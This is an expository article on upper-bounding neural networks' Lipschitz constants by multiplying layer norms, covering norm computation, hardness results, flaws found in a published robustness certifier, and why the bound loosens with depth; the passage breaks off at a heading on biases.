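# Bounding a neural network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying layer norms, and how the bound is tightened

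## What does multiplying layer norms prove about a network?

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network measures how sensitive its output is to changes in its input. It is the smallest number L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Researchers use it to study generalization, training stability and robustness, especially against adversarial examples (inputs altered very slightly to make the network misclassify them). The exact value is usually infeasible to compute, so most work relies on upper bounds. The bound that takes the least computation is found by calculating the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, then multiplying these factors together. This layer-norm product is never smaller than the true constant but is often much larger, and the gap typically grows with the network's depth. Papers also call it the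 trivial bound or the norm-product bound. It is unrelated to the LayerNorm layer in transformers.

### Lipschitz constants and operator norms

A plain feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b (the bias), and applies an activation function to every coordinate; the last layer usually leaves the activation out. The most common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The following example network is small enough to work out by hand:

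f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), with W₁ = [[2, 0], [1, 1]] and W₂ = [1, −1].

It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. Written out, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The Lipschitz constant of f, or Lip(f), is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a vector. Here the norm is Euclidean length, and a different norm would generally give a different constant. If x and y are restricted to a region, usually a ball around one input, the smallest L that works is the local Lipschitz constant on that region. It is never larger than the global constant.

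Many papers call any L that satisfies the inequality "a" Lipschitz constant, and *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) uses the term for the product of layer norms. A reader who mistakes such a bound for the true constant may think a network is far more sensitive than it is.

A matrix W stretches some vectors more than others. Its operator norm, written ‖W‖, is the largest value that ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ can take, and it is called the spectral norm when length is Euclidean. A 2 × 2 matrix turns the circle of vectors of length 1 into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the matrix's singular values, and the larger one is the spectral norm. The first right singular vector is the input direction that the matrix sends to the long axis, and the first left singular vector is the direction of the long axis.

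The singular values of W₁ are 2.288 and 0.874. W₁ stretches the direction (0.973, 0.230) most and maps it to the direction (0.851, 0.526). W₂ has a single row, so its spectral norm is the length of that row, √2 ≈ 1.414.

The Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer is exactly the spectral norm of its weight matrix W. The bias b has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another: (Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y).

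### Two derivations of the product

The first derivation needs only the definition. Suppose one map has Lipschitz constant 3 and a second map, applied to its output, has constant 2. Two points at distance 1 are at most 3 apart after the first map, and so at most 6 apart after the second. In general the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants. ReLU fits into the chain easily. For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) are no further apart than a and b were, and since this holds for every coordinate it holds for the whole vector. ReLU therefore has constant 1, and a ReLU network with n weight matrices satisfies

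Lip(f) ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ · … · ‖W₁‖.

For the example network, the product is 1.414 × 2.288 = 3.236. Any two inputs 0.1 apart therefore have outputs at most 0.3236 apart, and we know this without running the network on any data.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit the first bound of this kind to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that drew attention to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues derived the bound by composition, as above, and noted that a small bound rules out large changes in output from small changes in input, but a large bound does not show that such changes occur, because it may be loose. *Parseval Networks* (2017) contains the same layer-by-layer rule in a form that also covers networks with branches.

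The second derivation uses slopes. For a function of one variable, the steepest slope limits how fast the output can change. For a function with several inputs and outputs, the Jacobian J(x) takes the place of the slope. Its entries are the rates at which each output changes with each input at x. Along the straight line from x to y, each small step changes the output by at most the largest ‖J‖ times the step's length. Conversely, a short enough step from the point where ‖J‖ is largest, in the direction J stretches most, changes the output at a rate arbitrarily close to that maximum. So Lip(f) is the largest value of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs (strictly, the supremum over the inputs where J exists).

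In a ReLU network the Jacobian has a simple form. At a given input, each hidden neuron is either on, and ReLU has slope 1, or off, and ReLU has slope 0. Put the slopes of one layer on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros elsewhere. This is the layer's activation mask at that input. By the chain rule,

J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁.

The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. Each mask has norm at most 1, because no entry on its diagonal exceeds 1, so we can drop the mask norms from the bound, which again leaves the product of the layer norms.

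Both derivations give the same bound, but the second derives the exact constant first, which makes it easier to see what the bound discards. The mask maximum is the largest norm of the matrix product over all masks, including any that no real input produces. It lies between the exact constant and the layer-norm product, and Scaman and Virmaux use it as the starting point for a tighter bound.

The mask maximum can exceed the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its constant is 1. Its two neurons are never both on, since x and −x cannot both be positive. But the mask maximum is taken over all masks, including the one with both on, which gives 2.

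The same function shows how the chain rule can fail for ReLU networks. ReLU has no slope at zero, so a program that computes Jacobians must pick one. At x = 0, the chain rule returns 2 if the program picks slope 1 and 0 if it picks slope 0, but the function's true slope is 1. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) raises this problem for exact computation. The upper bound still holds, because the mask has norm at most 1 for any chosen slope between 0 and 1. The formula for the true constant also still holds, because it can skip the points where the network has no Jacobian. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) defends the mask form of the chain rule for ReLU networks on the ground that each kink involves only one variable, but cautions that this argument does not extend to networks in general.

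### Activation constants

Each activation layer also multiplies the bound by the steepest slope of its activation function. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives this slope as 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU.

The sigmoid s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has slope s(1 − s). Since s lies between 0 and 1, the slope is at most 1/4, which it reaches at x = 0, so the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid among the functions with constant 1, and Luo and colleagues correct them. A bound that uses 1 is still valid, but each sigmoid layer makes it four times larger than necessary. If the example network had sigmoids instead of ReLUs, the product would be 0.809 with a constant of 1/4 and 3.236 with a constant of 1. Over ten activation layers, using 1 would make the bound 4¹⁰ times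 larger, or about a million times.

GELU and Swish have slopes that exceed 1 in places, so the product of spectral norms alone is no longer a proven upper bound. GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so in a network with ten GELU layers, multiplying the product by 1.13¹⁰, or roughly 3.4, restores the bound.

### The true constant of the example network

The example network has two hidden neurons and therefore four masks, few enough to list.

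| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | W₂D₁W₁ | Norm | An input with this mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | [0, 0] | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| on | off | [2, 0] | 2 | (1, −2) |
| off | on | [−1, −1] | 1.414 | (−1, 2) |
| on | on | [1, −1] | 1.414 | (1, 0) |

The largest norm is 2. Every mask occurs, as the last column shows, because W₁ is invertible, so W₁x can be any vector and its two coordinates can have any combination of signs. The Lipschitz constant therefore equals the largest norm over the masks, which gives Lip(f) = 2. The inputs (1, −3) and (2, −3) confirm this, since they are 1 apart and their outputs are 2 and 4. The layer-norm product of 3.236 is about 62% too high.

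Deleting the ReLU leaves the linear map W₂W₁ = [1, −1], with norm 1.414. The network with ReLU is more sensitive, with a Lipschitz constant of 2, even though ReLU itself never increases a distance. This is because the two neurons partly cancel in the output when both are on, and ReLU can switch off the one that does the cancelling. Multiplying the weight matrices together first and taking a single norm is therefore not a safe shortcut, since here it would give an upper bound of 1.414, which is below the true constant.

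The product also doesn't account for cancellation. If W₂ changes from [1, −1] to [1, 1], both layer norms stay the same, and so does their product. But with both neurons on, the Jacobian is now [3, 1], and the true constant rises to √10, or about 3.162, so the bound goes from quite loose to nearly exact.

### Why not compute the constant exactly?

Listing masks works for two neurons, but 20 neurons have about a million masks, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two weight matrices. So no method, even one that avoids listing masks, can be fast on every network unless P = NP. That would mean that a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable is easy.

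The proof turns a known hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, into a question about a Lipschitz constant. Given a suitable symmetric matrix H, the hard problem is to find the largest value of σᵀHσ when every coordinate of σ lies between 0 and 1.

1. Factor H as AAᵀ, with A a square invertible matrix. This is possible because the hard problem allows H to be positive definite.
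2. Build the network that computes Ax, applies ReLU, and adds up the results. Its first weight matrix is A and its second is a row of ones.
3. For a mask with diagonal σ, the Jacobian is the row vector σᵀA. Its squared length is σᵀAAᵀσ, which is σᵀHσ.
4. Since A is invertible, every mask occurs, just as in the example network. The squared Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest value of σᵀHσ over all σ made of zeros and ones.
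5. Those σ are the corners of the cube, and a convex function on a cube always has a maximum at a corner. The squared constant thus equals the answer to the original problem.

A fast method for computing Lipschitz constants would also solve the quadratic problem quickly. (The paper's appendix calls the sum in step 3 the spectral norm, but the sum is the square of that norm.) The example network with W₂ = [1, 1] is a small instance of the problem. Its matrix is H = [[4, 2], [2, 2]], and the quadratic equals 0, 4, 2 and 10 at the four corners, so the Lipschitz constant is √10.

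Recent work shows that the hard cases include simple networks and remain under some realistic restrictions. The network in the reduction is a plain sum of ReLUs, a convex function whose minimum is easy to find. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that this network's Lipschitz constant is hard to compute even under tight limits on the first-layer weights.

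The exact Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network is easier to compute when the network has few inputs. With two inputs and no biases, the lines on which neurons switch divide the plane into at most two regions per neuron, and each region has one mask, so there are few masks to check. With m neurons and d inputs, though, the number of regions can grow like m^(d−1), which is too many to check for an image with hundreds of pixels. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove that going through the regions is essentially the best any exact algorithm can do, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. For deep networks, the problem can be hard even with a single input. Stacking small tent-shaped functions folds a line segment repeatedly, and each fold doubles the number of linear pieces.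 *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses such folds to show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of every one-input network to within a factor below 22/21.

Unless P = NP, any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that is always computable in polynomial time, including the layer-norm product, will overshoot by more than any chosen factor on some network with three weight matrices. The argument in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) relies on the fact that deciding whether a two-layer network ever outputs a positive number is NP-hard. Adding a ReLU to the output of a two-layer network without biases gives a new network whose Lipschitz constant is 0 if the original never outputs a positive number, and positive otherwise. An estimate that is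 correct to within any fixed factor would distinguish these two cases, and so solve the NP-hard problem. A simple example shows that the layer-norm product can overshoot this way, without using complexity theory. The network ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is zero for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its weights 1 and −1 both have norm 1, so its layer-norm product is 1.

Exact answers are still possible for particular networks. *ExLipBaB* (2026) describes an algorithm for piecewise linear networks that splits the input space into smaller and smaller regions until the Lipschitz constant on each is easy to compute. If a full run would take too long, the user can stop it at any point and still have proven upper and lower bounds.

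## How is a layer's norm computed, and is the result a true upper bound?

The product of layer norms is a proven upper bound only if no layer's norm is underestimated. A singular value decomposition computes a spectral norm to nearly full machine precision, but it is slow for large matrices. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* that it took 1.47 seconds for a 2,000 × 1,000 matrix. Training code may need every layer's norm thousands of times, so many programs use power iteration, which is much faster but approaches the norm from below.

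### Power iteration

Power iteration looks for the direction that the matrix W stretches most.

1. Pick a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Multiply Wv by the transpose Wᵀ, scale the result to length 1, and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the estimate stops changing.

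This works because each round multiplies the part of v along each right singular vector of W by the square of the matching singular value, so the part along the first singular vector grows fastest and v turns towards it. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, the part along the second singular vector shrinks relative to the first by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)² per round.

The same split shows that the estimate is never too high. When v has length 1, ‖Wv‖² is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, σ₁². The weights are the squares of the parts, so the error in the estimate is eventually multiplied by about (σ₂/σ₁)⁴ each round. For W₁ in the example network, this factor is about 1/47. If σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, each round removes only about 4% of the error.

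Power iteration on W₁, started at (0, 1), gives the estimates 1, 2 and 2.280, which approach the true norm of 2.288. Stopping at the first estimate would give a layer-norm product of 1 × 1.414 = 1.414, which is not an upper bound because the network's true Lipschitz constant is 2. The second estimate gives 2.828, which is a valid bound only because the product of the true norms exceeds the Lipschitz constant by more than the error in the estimate lowers it. The user can't tell from the calculation whether the result is a valid bound.

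The method also fails if v starts exactly perpendicular to the first right singular vector. In exact arithmetic, v then stays perpendicular, and the estimates for W₁ would stay at 0.874. A random start is almost never exactly perpendicular, but a proof cannot assume that it isn't.

Each round takes only one multiplication by W and one by Wᵀ. On the 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, Delattre and colleagues found that 10 rounds took about a millisecond and gave an estimate 3.3% too low on average, while 100 rounds took ten milliseconds and left an error of 0.14%. Full convergence often took more than 2,000 rounds, and up to 5,000 for some matrices. If the estimate for every layer of a 20-layer network were 3.3% too low, their product would be about half of what it should be.

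For convolutional layers, even writing down the matrix is a problem. A convolution with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 weights, but on images of 56 × 56 pixels its matrix has about 40 billion entries, most of them zero. Scaman and Virmaux avoid building it. For a layer f(x) = Mx + b, the bias cancels in f(x) − f(0), which leaves Mx. Now define

g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(0)‖².

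The gradient of g is MᵀMx, the vector that one round of power iteration needs. Deep learning libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, so a round takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the layer. This works for any layer of the form Mx + b, but the estimates approach the norm from below.

### Gram iteration

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value.

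On its own, the Frobenius norm is a loose bound. In the networks Murray (2026) tested in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, simple formulas of this kind overestimated the hidden layers' norms by factors of 4 to 16, so the products of the norms were too large by factors of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

Delattre and colleagues tighten the bound by replacing W with its Gram matrix WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of those of W. The square root of the Gram matrix's Frobenius norm is therefore again an upper bound on ‖W‖. Taking the Gram matrix of the result squares the singular values again, and so on. After t such steps the bound is

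(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(t+1).

This is at least σ₁ for every t, because the sum contains σ₁^p and the other terms are not negative. As p grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum and the bound falls towards σ₁.

The squared entries of W₁ add up to 6, so the first bound on its norm is √6 ≈ 2.449. Its Gram matrix is [[5, 1], [1, 1]], which has Frobenius norm √28, and the square root of that norm gives a second bound of 2.300. One more step gives 2.2884, while the true norm is 2.2882. Multiplying the layer bounds at each step gives 3.464, 3.253 and 3.236 for the example network, all of which are valid upper bounds.

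Gram iteration converges quickly because each iteration squares the ratio of each other singular value to the largest. In the tests on 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, it always converged in fewer than 15 iterations. Ten iterations took 1.8 milliseconds and left an overestimate of less than 0.001%. Convergence is slowest when all the singular values are equal, but even with 1,000 of them, the overestimate after ten iterations is at most 0.34% by the formula above.

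Each Gram step multiplies two matrices, which takes far more arithmetic than multiplying a matrix by a vector, though graphics processors do it efficiently. It also needs the matrix itself, so it cannot use Scaman and Virmaux's gradient trick. Repeated squaring produces numbers too large for the computer to store, so the program divides by the Frobenius norm at each step, then undoes the divisions at the end so that the result is still an upper bound.

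### Norms of convolutional layers

A convolution computes each output pixel from a small patch of the input. At the border, part of the patch lies outside the image, and padding fills in the missing pixels. Most networks use zero padding, which fills them with zeros. Circular padding takes them from the opposite edge, as if the image wrapped around.

Circular padding makes the norm much easier to compute, because the layer then processes every pixel the same way. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which splits the layer's matrix into blocks, one per wave frequency. For an image of n × n pixels there are n² blocks, each with only one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's spectral norm is the largest of the block norms. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2019) compute each block norm by singular value decomposition, which is exact but slow. Delattre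 and colleagues run Gram iteration on all the blocks in parallel.

The circular norm is not always an upper bound on the norm of a layer with zero padding. For a one-dimensional image of three pixels and the kernel (−1, 2, −1), the circular layer has norm 3, but the zero-padded layer has norm 2 + √2 ≈ 3.414. This also happens in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Delattre and colleagues list one of its layers with a circular norm of 4.39 and a reference value of 4.41, which they computed by power iteration with zero padding. Power iteration never overestimates the norm, so the zero-padded norm of that layer must be at least 4.41, although they describe their circular values for ResNet18 as always above the reference. In most of the other layers, the two values are nearly equal.

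The circular norm is a true upper bound for the zero-padded layer if it is computed for a slightly larger image, with each side longer by (k − 1)/2 pixels for a kernel of odd width k. The extra pixels keep opposite edges of the original image from affecting each other, so the zero-padded matrix is part of the larger circular matrix, and removing rows and columns never increases a matrix's norm. In the example, a circular image of four pixels gives a norm of 4, which is above the zero-padded norm of 3.414. Delattre and colleagues also propose saving time on large images by computing the norm on a smaller grid and multiplying it by a correction factor. The factor they print is 2⌊k/2⌋ divided by the grid's side length, which is 1/16 for a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 grid. Multiplying by it would shrink the bound, so the formula cannot be right as printed.

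Faster methods use only the kernel, written as a matrix with one row per output channel. This matrix maps each k × k patch to one output pixel. Some training code, following Miyato and colleagues (2018), uses the matrix's norm in place of the layer's norm, but it can be smaller than the layer's norm. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) has a matrix norm of √3 ≈ 1.73, but the layer triples a constant image everywhere except at the edges, so its norm is close to 3 on long images. For two-dimensional images, multiplying the matrix's norm by k gives a true upper bound, because each pixel appears in at most k² patches, so the patches' squared lengths add up to at most k² times the image's squared length.

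Singla and Feizi (2021) take the smallest of four bounds of this kind, and Yi (2021) proved that such bounds also hold for zero padding. But Singla and Feizi's code computes the small matrices' norms by power iteration, so the result can be too low. For one ResNet18 layer with a 1 × 1 kernel, it returned 2.03 where the norm is about 2.05. The bound equals the norm for a 1 × 1 kernel, so any underestimate from power iteration puts the result below the norm. Araujo and colleagues (2021) use a closed formula that avoids iteration and is always valid with zero padding, but for one ResNet18 layer it is nearly eight times too large.

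These errors multiply across layers. Delattre and colleagues measured the bound for the whole of ResNet18 under each method. The following table gives each bound divided by the value from 100 rounds of power iteration on the zero-padded layers.

| Method | Padding | Proven upper bound? | Relative size of the ResNet18 bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration on the layer | zero | no | 1 | 0.71 s |
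| Fourier blocks, singular value decomposition | circular | yes | 1.47 | 185 s |
| Fourier blocks, Gram iteration | circular | yes | 1.47 | 0.039 s |
| Smallest of four kernel bounds, power iteration | either | no | 88 | 0.50 s |
| Closed formula | zero | yes | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.039 s |

### A flaw in a published certifier

Underestimated norms matter most when a program uses them to issue certificates. A certificate is a proof that no input change below a given size alters the prediction. To issue one, the program checks that the highest output exceeds every other output by more than the maximum permitted size of the input change times a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two outputs. If the bound is too small, the program may certify a prediction that an attacker can change.

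Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found this problem in the code that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published with GloRo, their method for training robust networks. The code used power iteration, which is unsound, and also had a scaling bug. To avoid dividing by zero, it divided each vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which makes almost no difference for vectors of ordinary length but causes a serious error for very short ones.

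Their example is a network whose first layer has a single weight of 0.00001, followed by a layer with weights 1 and −1. A round of power iteration multiplies the vector by the square of the first weight, which is 10⁻¹⁰. The added 10⁻⁹ is ten times the vector's length, so the division leaves the vector far too short, and the error builds up over the rounds. The program estimated the first layer's norm as 0.00000943, although the true norm is the weight, 0.00001. Its bound on the difference between the two outputs was 0.0000189, below the true value of 0.00002, and the program certified predictions that were not robust.

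An attacker could exploit this bug on a realistic network. Tobler and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on MNIST, with no protection against adversarial examples. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the product of the two layers' norms unchanged. Once the weights were small enough, the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified against changes of length 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

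They found two other faults. The program certified any prediction for which all outputs were equal, even though a tiny change in the input can then make one output the largest. And for weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding turned the computed Lipschitz bounds into zero, so the program certified every prediction.

Their replacement is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about the code. It computes norms by Gram iteration in exact fractions. These fractions would grow longer with every squaring, so the program truncates each entry to 16 decimal places. If E is the matrix of the parts it cuts off, the norm before truncation is at most the norm after truncation plus ‖E‖, so the program adds a bound on ‖E‖ to its running total. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. That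 average is never below √x, so no rounding or approximation in the norm calculation can make the result smaller than the true norm. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

The stricter calculation loses very few certificates. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of test images against changes of length 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. The main drawback is the time needed to compute the norms, which was 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

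### Rounding in the network itself

The verified certifier does its own arithmetic exactly, but its proof assumes that the network does too. Real networks usually run in float32, a number format with about seven significant decimal digits, which introduces small rounding errors. Murray tested whether the slack in the layer-norm product absorbs these errors, using the three networks from the earlier paper, which classify MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 photographs.

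Murray found false certificates for all three, but only for tiny input changes, with lengths between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found none for ordinary test images and the usual perturbation sizes. An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound, so the certifier treated the network as before. But neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding the bias causes large rounding errors that remain after its effect is subtracted.

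The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates. The search could miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

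A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so the float32 network has no Lipschitz constant in the usual sense. Murray instead keeps the constant L of the exact network and treats rounding as a separate cost. Suppose the winning output leads another by m at input x, as measured in float32, and the input may move by up to ε. The lead can shrink in three ways:

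- the exact lead at x may be smaller than the measured one, by at most E₁;
- moving from x to a nearby input may reduce the exact lead by at most Lε;
- at the nearby input, the float32 lead may be smaller than the exact one, by at most E₂.

The certifier therefore requires m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0 for every competing output. It also checks that no number in the calculation can grow too large for the format.

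The rounding bounds come from a layer-by-layer calculation much like the layer-norm product. Let D be the largest possible rounding error in the vector that enters a layer, r the largest possible length of that vector, and n its number of entries. For a ReLU layer without biases, the error after the layer is at most about

‖W‖ · D + (n + 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · ‖|W|‖ · r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The first term is the old error, stretched by the layer, and the second is the new error from the layer's own arithmetic. In the example network, inputs of length at most 1 give an error of at most about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ after the first layer and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ in the output. The new error grows with the length of the vector, which is why large biases are so damaging.

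Murray also made the norm calculation faster. He runs Gram iteration in float64, a format with about 16 significant digits, and adds a proven bound on the rounding error at each step. For the CIFAR-10 network, this took 19.5 seconds on a laptop instead of many hours. The results for all three image networks agreed with the exact method to about ten digits.

Accounting for rounding removes few certificates on most networks. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified, first assuming exact arithmetic and then including float32 rounding. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64, which let him measure the rounding error at each input and replace some worst-case values with smaller ones.

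| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

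The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its input vectors are long compared with the permitted change. Their typical length is about 207 times that change, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, while the slack needed for Lε grows only with the permitted change, so rounding matters much more on CIFAR-10. The network's size is not the cause, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

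The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and certified nothing at the usual perturbation sizes on the three sabotaged networks. It also certifies nothing when networks run in float16, a format with only about three significant digits, because the rounding bounds become too large. A computer has checked the proofs behind the method but not the Python program that implements it, so the program could still contain a coding mistake like the one in the GloRo certifier. The theory also requires activations that add no rounding, such as ReLU, and does not yet cover hardware that merges or reorders operations in ways that depart from standard floating-point rules.

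## Why does the product overshoot more with each added layer?

The layer-norm product multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, so it is exact only if a single small change in the input can receive the largest stretch in every layer. With one weight matrix, we can pick the change that the matrix stretches most. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the product stays exact for almost every square weight matrix with an activation layer before or after it. But a second weight matrix receives whatever direction the first matrix and the activation produce, which may not be the one it stretches most. A network with n weight matrices has n − 1 junctions, places where an activation sits between two weight matrices, and the product can lose accuracy at each one.

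### The condition for equality

Scaman and Virmaux give the condition under which the product equals the true constant. At some input, the activation mask at every junction must carry the first left singular vector of the layer before it onto the first right singular vector of the layer after it. To see why, follow a small change through the first junction:

1. W₁ stretches the change by the full ‖W₁‖ only if the change points along W₁'s first right singular vector. It then leaves W₁ along the first left singular vector, u.
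2. The mask multiplies each coordinate of u by a slope between 0 and 1. The change keeps its full length only if the slope is 1 wherever u has a nonzero coordinate, and in that case the mask leaves u as it was.
3. W₂ stretches the result by the full ‖W₂‖ only if u points along W₂'s own first right singular vector, v, or directly opposite to it.

For ReLU, then, the condition is stricter than it first sounds. A mask can't turn u towards v without shortening it, so the two vectors must already be parallel, and every neuron that carries part of u must be on. (If a matrix stretches several directions equally, any of them will do.)

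In the example network, u = (0.851, 0.526) and v = (0.707, −0.707) are about 77 degrees apart. The best mask switches off the second neuron, leaving (0.851, 0), whose component along v is 0.602. The input change that W₁ stretches most is therefore stretched by 0.602 × 3.236 = 1.95 in total. The input direction (1, 0) is stretched slightly more, by a factor of 2, which is the true constant and 62% of the product. If W₂ is [1, 1] instead, v becomes (0.707, 0.707), which is nearly parallel to u, and the true constant is 98% of the product.

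### How the losses compound

If every junction keeps a fraction c of the product, the true constant of an n-layer network is c^(n−1) times the product. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, there are nine junctions, so the product is 2⁹ = 512 times the true constant. With c = 0.9, it is 2.6 times the true constant at ten layers and about 175 times at fifty. Real junctions don't all lose the same fraction, but the ratio still grows exponentially as long as the average loss doesn't shrink with depth.

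Scaman and Virmaux calculate c for the case where u and v are independent random directions in a very wide layer. The component of u along v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ over the neurons. About half of these products are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel when every neuron is on. The best mask keeps the neurons whose products have one sign and switches off the rest. The product of two independent standard normal numbers has an average absolute value of 2/π, and keeping one sign keeps half of that, so the component tends to 1/π, or about 0.32. The product of layer norms would then overshoot by a factor of π⁴ ≈ 97 for five layers and about 30,000 for ten.

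This calculation assumes that each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other. If a matrix stretches other directions almost as much, they carry part of the change past the junction, as the direction (1, 0) did above. Trained layers are also not independent, so 1/π is a guide to how bad misalignment can get rather than a prediction for a real network.

### Separating the causes

A function from Kuang and colleagues, the difference of two scaled activations, is simple enough to show how much each cause contributes. With ReLU and scales of 3 and 2, it is

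f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x).

The layer norms are √13 and √2, and their product is 5.10. The mask maximum is 3, which occurs when the first neuron is on and the second is off. But no input produces that mask, because both neurons switch on at x = 0. The slope of f is therefore 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The drop from 5.10 to 3 occurs because no mask can align the two layers' directions. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this kind of looseness to the product holding for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1, without using the tighter limits on ReLU's slope. If the activation's slope could be anything from −1 to 1, the two terms could add up to 3 + 2 = 5. ReLU's slope is never negative, so 3 is the most it can reach. Almost all of the drop therefore comes from ruling out negative slopes.

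The drop from 3 to 1 occurs because no input produces the mask with only the first neuron on, but adding a bias can make that mask occur. If the second neuron becomes ReLU(2x − 1), it switches on at x = 0.5, so only the first neuron is on between 0 and 0.5, and the true constant rises to 3. The product stays at 5.10 because the weights haven't changed.

### Masks that no input produces

Impossible masks can make the product wrong by any amount, even when no direction is misaligned. Kuang and colleagues give a version of the earlier example ReLU(−ReLU(x)) with large weights:

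y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The output z is again always 0, so the true constant is 0, but the product is now 1,000,000. The second neuron is dead, meaning it stays off for every input. Comparing singular vectors would not improve the bound, because each layer here has only one neuron, which leaves only one direction and nothing to misalign. The mask maximum is also 1,000,000, because it includes the mask with both neurons on.

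Dead neurons can be much harder to spot in a deep network. Kuang and colleagues describe a neuron of the form

1,000,000 × ReLU(b − a − ReLU(z − a)),

where z is the value of a neuron in the previous layer and a is less than b. The output is constant while z is below a, falls with slope −1,000,000 as z goes from a to b, and is 0 from there on. If the earlier layers never produce a z between a and b, the output never changes. If they do, the neuron magnifies changes in z a million times. To know which case holds, one has to know the range of z over all inputs, which is intractable to compute in general.

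### Biases

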